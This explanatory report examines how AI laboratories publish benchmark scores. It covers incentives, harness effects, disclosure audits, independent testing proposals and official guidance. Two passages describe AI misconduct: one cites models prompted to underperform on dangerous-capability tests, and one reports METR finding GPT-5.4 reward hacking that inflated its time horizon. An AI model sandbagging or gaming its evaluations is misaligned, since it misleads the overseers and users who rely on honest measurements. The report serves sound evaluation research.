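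Outsiders do sometimes check the most famous scores. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published GPQA scores with its own, and Fortune noticed changes to OpenAI's launch table within a day. Less prominent scores probably get much less attention. Criticism may also have little effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the announcements mentioning the test came after that report. But the test was new that year and still spreading, so it might have spread even faster without the criticism.

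### Other explanations

A laboratory's favorable score for its own model is not enough to show a commercial motive. The staff may have been in a hurry, may have tuned the model in ways that customers can copy, or may know their own model best. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern in the scores.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | Questionable choices mostly favour the product on sale, especially on prominent tests | Such choices hurt the new model as often as they help it |
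| Haste | Errors go in both directions and are most common near a launch | Errors keep favouring the publisher when there is plenty of time |
| Honest tuning | Customers can use the same settings and get similar results | The tuned version is not the one on sale |
| Better knowledge of one's own model | Every developer gets higher scores from its own model than outsiders do | The gap remains when outsiders use the developer's settings |

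If every error favours the publisher, haste alone is unlikely to explain them. But honest tuning and better knowledge would also raise the publisher's scores for its own model, so the direction of the errors cannot rule them out. For example, developers' GPQA scores were on average slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and commercial incentives, tuning and better knowledge could each explain that difference equally well.

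Haste can also produce one-sided errors if staff check some results more carefully than others. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, lists faults that can lower a score, including bugs in the test software, overly strict answer checkers and server errors. A laboratory's staff are likely to notice when their own model does surprisingly badly, but they may miss an error that lowers a rival's score because they don't know what that score should be.

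Suppose each score has a technical fault that is equally likely to raise or lower it by 3 points. If staff find and fix only the faults that lower their own model's scores, their published scores will be 1.5 points too high on average. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a commercial incentive may still be part of the cause if it makes staff more eager to investigate bad results than good ones.

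Corrections offer a way to test for such a bias. If companies make honest mistakes equally often in both directions and correct them all, about half of the corrections should help the new model. With 20 independent corrections, 15 or more would help it only about 2% of the time by chance. In Fortune's comparison of OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, eight scores changed, and the first change made the new model look better in four cases and worse in four. That fits haste better than a consistent effort to flatter the model, but eight changes from one launch are too few to settle the question, and some probably shared a cause.

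Llama 4 is stronger evidence that incentives affect published scores. Meta tuned a special version for Arena voters and advertised its rank while releasing a different one, which haste does not explain. Meta also tested many variants privately, so it could choose the one that scored best. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is unusually direct evidence that someone selected results on purpose, although it comes from one person and concerns one release.

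Incentives do not always lead companies to hide bad results. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included five rows in which a rival led. These rows do not disprove the incentive explanation, because admitting a few losses can make a table more credible. But if tables with and without losses both count as evidence of commercial motives, the explanation predicts very little unless it specifies in advance which results a company will leave out.

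Tests on which a company would prefer a low score could provide better evidence. A high score for dangerous abilities may bring more regulation, so a company could have an incentive to allow a model far fewer tokens on those tests than on ordinary coding tests. A company that tuned its tests honestly would be expected to put similar effort into both. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their normal scores on harmless ones. This shows that a developer could understate a model's abilities, but not that any company has done so. Companies also sometimes advertise abilities that could be dangerous, such as finding security flaws, so they may not always prefer a low score on these tests.

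A laboratory's internal records would be more conclusive, because a dated list of runs would show whether staff chose a setting before or after they saw its score. An outside group could test the effect of unequal tuning by spending the same amount of time and money tuning each rival's model. If the publisher's lead then disappeared, it had come from a difference in effort. That still would not reveal whether the publisher had tuned its rivals' models poorly on purpose or didn't know how to run them well.

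### Testers who need laboratories' money or access

Independent testers have incentives too. Staff at Epoch AI say in *Are AI benchmarks doomed* that building a new benchmark can now cost millions of dollars. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. AI companies can pay for this work, and only they can offer access to models before release. A tester that publishes a result that embarrasses a company may worry about losing both funding and early access.

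OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and the Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks. Neither arrangement proves the scores are biased. Testers also have a strong reason to be accurate, because people will ignore results from a tester that has lost its reputation for independence.

ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI laboratories, describes its safeguards in its testing policy:

- It publishes the names of all donors and says they get no special access to its private tasks and no influence over its methods.
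- Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles or jobs at a laboratory, including jobs they are still negotiating. They cannot take part in decisions about testing that laboratory's models or publishing the results.
- Three outside academics review its methods and its policy.
- It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Sponsors cannot delay this.

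The deadline is probably the most useful of these, because it stops a laboratory from suppressing a bad score for a model it goes on to sell. But the policy sets no deadline for unreleased models, so a laboratory could in principle have ARC Prize test two checkpoints and release only the one that scored higher. ARC Prize tries to discourage this by telling companies not to use its tests as a development tool. The academics review the general approach rather than each result, so outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize to follow its own rules.

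ARC Prize also uses commercial pressure as a safeguard. To qualify for its verified leaderboard, a commercial model service normally needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers has to make its models useful for many tasks, so it has less freedom to build one that is good only at the benchmark. This is a reasonable argument against extreme specialisation, but the revenue requirement does not stop a successful company from choosing the settings that give a generally good model its highest score. Esposito and Zhang instead recommend sustained public funding for benchmarks, with independent oversight, which would make testers less dependent on the companies they assess.

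## Proposed rules for reporting and comparing scores

A laboratory needs one kind of test to show the most its model can do and another to show that its model beats a rival's. In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI asks them to state which of these claims a score supports and explains what each claim requires.

| | What a system can do at its best | Which system is better under equal conditions |
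|---|---|---|
| Harness | The strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| Budget | What such a user would reasonably spend | The same for every system |
| What to report | Harness, tools, tuning, tokens, cost, time, and why the set-up is realistic | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |

OpenAI treats tests of safeguards as a separate case, in which the tester has to use the strongest attack that a realistic attacker would have the resources to carry out.

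A score produced to support one claim can mislead when someone uses it to support the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, from a shared harness, was a poor guide to the model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from a set-up that suited the model, shows what that system can do, but OpenAI's launch table put it in the same row as two scores from the minimal harness. That row met neither of the standards OpenAI had published three months earlier, although OpenAI wrote them for outside testers, not for its own launch posts.

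Choosing several harnesses in advance makes it less likely that equal conditions will understate one model's ability. ARC Prize now does something similar by reporting scores from two harnesses. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as the shared harness for coding tests. Anyone can inspect this open-source tool, but OpenAI's models are probably better adapted to it than rival models are, so a fair test would need at least one other harness.

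Best-effort scores have a different weakness, because more spending might have raised them. If performance is still improving at the largest budget, OpenAI wants testers to call the result a lower bound. It also recommends that testers report the expected cost per success when they can measure success over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average and pays c/p. At $10 an attempt, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, which may be cheap for an attacker. This calculation works for one task but not for a benchmark average. If a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, using the 50% average gives $20 per success, but the two tasks actually cost about $11 and $100.

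### The Harness Card

Readers need to know the test conditions to judge which claim a score supports. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card, a form with seven headings: the machine and its time limits, the tools, the model's context and memory, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on the model's work, and the model's permissions.

The card would show that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much that difference affected the scores. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues want testers to run at least two models in at least two harnesses. They tried a larger version, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two runs of each model and harness combination.

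| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The improved harness summarised old steps and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier point after a mistake. The variance of a model's scores across the harnesses averaged 18.5 squared percentage points, while the variance across models within one harness averaged 2.4. Changing the harness therefore produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

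That ratio depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. If Kimi K2.6 had been 20 points weaker in every harness, the ratio would have been about 0.2. They limit their claim to models of similar ability. They also report that switching harnesses reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

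The experiment's recorded runs cost only about $216, which is a useful answer to complaints about cost. Longer tests are far more expensive, as ARC Prize's bills show, and a second harness roughly doubles the price. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure also has a limit, because a laboratory can search for the harness that gives its model the highest score and then fill in the card honestly.

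### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how much of this information researchers already publish. They had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was nominally the same model. The testers had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

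The audit covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static tests such as MMLU. Each paper was scored in five fields, with 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Its overall score was the average of its scores in the fields that applied to it.

| Field | What it covers | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, choice of tasks, marking program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
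| Harness | Software, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | A count of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its software environment exactly. Some named a tag, which is a label for a packaged environment that a developer can later move to a different package. A digest is a code computed from the package's contents, so it would change whenever they did.

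Twelve well-known papers are too few to show what is typical, and a single auditor scored them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three marks. Three half-point changes in the same direction would move the agent average by only 0.04, so the gap between the agent and static averages does not depend on those judgements. The marks for cost are more doubtful, because MBPP, an older programming test, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper also reported training time. If MBPP had also got zero for cost, the static average would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

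The paper's own figures show that the harness field, which static tests lack, raises the agent average, although the paper suggests that the field lowers it. Without the field, the agent average would be 0.36.

Every zero in the audit was for missing information, and the researchers found no false statements. They therefore want the harness to write the record automatically after each run, and they published code additions of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source harnesses. Once a laboratory had installed such code, each further record would take almost no work. The audit did not cover launch tables, whose publishers may have stronger reasons to leave information out.

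### A record for one launch score

GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 0.3 points ahead of the next model in OpenAI's launch table. The record below applies the audit's fields to the information in OpenAI's launch post.

| Field | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | DeepSWE v1.1 | Whether all 113 tasks counted; version of the marking program |
| Harness | nothing | Name and version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment |
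| Model settings | GPT-6 Astra; best result at any effort | Winning effort level, levels tried, number of runs, checkpoint, date |
| Cost | nothing | Tokens, time and dollars |
| Failures | nothing | How many attempts failed through refusals, timeouts or wrong fixes |

By the audit's rules, this record would earn about 0.2, with partial credit for identity and model settings.

A reader can partly work out the number of runs from the score. If OpenAI used all 113 tasks and each attempt simply passed or failed, a single run could have produced 73.5% or 74.3%, but not 74.1%. Among run counts from one to six, only four runs can produce 74.1%, with 335 successes in 452 attempts. Four is a plausible guess because the benchmark's public leaderboard also uses four runs. A reader can't work out the harness or the effort level this way.

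A laboratory might object that its prompts and harness are trade secrets, and OpenAI's list of what testers should report makes an exception for confidential material. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form accepts a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. Two scores with the same hash almost certainly came from the same prompt, although outsiders still could not read it or repeat the test. The objection is weak for most of the missing items, because the effort level, number of runs and cost would reveal little about how OpenAI builds its software.

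### An audit trail for the benchmark

A score can be wrong even with a complete record, because the benchmark may mark good work as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was broken. One of the broken tasks required the agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The paper did not review any attempts marked as successes, so its figures do not show whether overall scores were too low.

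Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. The leaderboard's owner would report how people had reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what it had done about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remained. If some tasks are known to be sounder than others, each model would also get a second score on the sounder tasks alone. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 60 of the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. Its second score would be 340 out of 418, or 81.3%. Readers would also see that it had passed 73% of the flawed tasks, which might suggest that it had memorised some of them.

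Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reported that the model scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), but did not describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. A company that keeps its tasks secret could still publish the number of tasks, the results of a review and the share of tasks that reviewers rejected.

### Taking the tests out of developers' hands

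A more ambitious proposal would have an outside tester run every benchmark in a launch table. The company would give the tester access to its new model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks to run. The tester would commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company wanted to use its own harness, the tester would run the model in both that harness and a standard one, and publish both scores. Companies could also hand over their internal tests, which the tester would keep secret and run on rival models.

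This would remove most of the unexplained differences between launch tables. But a company could still request only the tests on which it expected to do well, so the tester would need a standard list for every model. The tester would also have to confirm that the checkpoint it received was the one the company released. Repeating some of the tasks on the public model after launch would reveal large differences, though small ones could be hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

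Supporters of the idea point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, and manufacturers cooperate because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI testers would have a harder job in one respect, because a commercial AI model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can change it, whereas a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer.

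A cheaper arrangement would be modeled on financial auditing, in which companies prepare their own accounts under common rules and an auditor checks them. A laboratory could run its own tests and show an auditor the logs, including those from unpublished runs. The auditor could read secret prompts and harness code under a confidentiality agreement. It could also count how many settings the laboratory had tried, which outsiders need to know to correct for luck. An auditor would still miss any run the laboratory did not log.

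Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise them. For AI, the proposal is to use non-profit testers funded by laboratories, governments and donors. No single funder would be essential, and the laboratories would have no seats on the testers' boards. This would reduce the pressure from any one company, but the testers would still depend on the industry for early access to models.

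Laboratories may not volunteer for outside testing, since each one now controls how its own results look. The first to accept it might gain a reputation for honesty and draw attention to its rivals' refusals. Governments and other large customers could apply more pressure by requiring independent scores before they sign contracts. Until then, laboratories could agree on common settings for public benchmarks and retest their current and older models.

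### Re-testing when the set-up changes

Independent testers also have to change their methods as models improve. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. It measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. Within each batch of estimates, METR uses the same tasks and scoring and a small set of harnesses. According to OpenAI, when METR added tasks and moved its tests to another software framework, it announced the change and re-tested models under the new set-up.

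Re-testing an old model in the new set-up separates progress from changes in measurement. Suppose an old model scored 60% in the old set-up and a new model scores 72% in the new one. If the old model scores 66% when re-tested in the new set-up, the new model's lead is 6 points, not 12. This works only while the old model is available, and laboratories eventually withdraw their models.

METR also reviews how models achieve their results. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the marking instead of doing the work. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those successes. A record of the harness and budget would not have shown the problem, so the tester also needs transcripts of what the model did.

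### What official bodies ask for

Official advice now covers many of these points, but little of it is binding. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that build, test or use AI systems. A company could apply it to the capability scores in a launch announcement.

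Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft recommends that testers document their settings, consider publishing results for each task, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The settings to document include the number of attempts per task, so a laboratory that followed the draft would fill at least one gap in the DeepSWE record.

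The Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of attempts per task as a trade-off between cost and precision. They want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, because an average score doesn't show how reliable a model is. Suppose two models both score 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If each model attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks, but the second does so on only about 17. The researchers tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

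The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its guide for testers in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide excludes agent tests, on which the harness matters most, from its scope. NAAIMES (2026) says that many of the practices still apply to these tests, but refers testers to NIST and METR for matters such as harness design.

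In July 2026, NIST also released draft templates for the information that companies publish about AI systems. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* says the templates are meant to make descriptions of models and datasets more consistent and comparable. A standard record of test conditions would fit well in such a template.

Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's own testing programme measures capability only in selected areas, using data that developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS, the programme will start with models that process images as well as text. It offers an independent score to compare with a company's own, but does not regulate how the company reports its results.

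The White House has concentrated on security. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of companies' advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government had not released the text, so outsiders could not see what harness or budget the framework required.

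The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open ones, to keep records of their testing process and results and give them to regulators on request. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also evaluate those models with standardised, up-to-date methods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for strong elicitation, because a weak test could miss a dangerous ability.

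These EU rules can require a company to explain its tests to a regulator, but they do not require it to list the harness, budget and number of attempts beside each score in a launch table. General laws against misleading advertising also apply to launch claims, but they set no specific standard for benchmark conditions.
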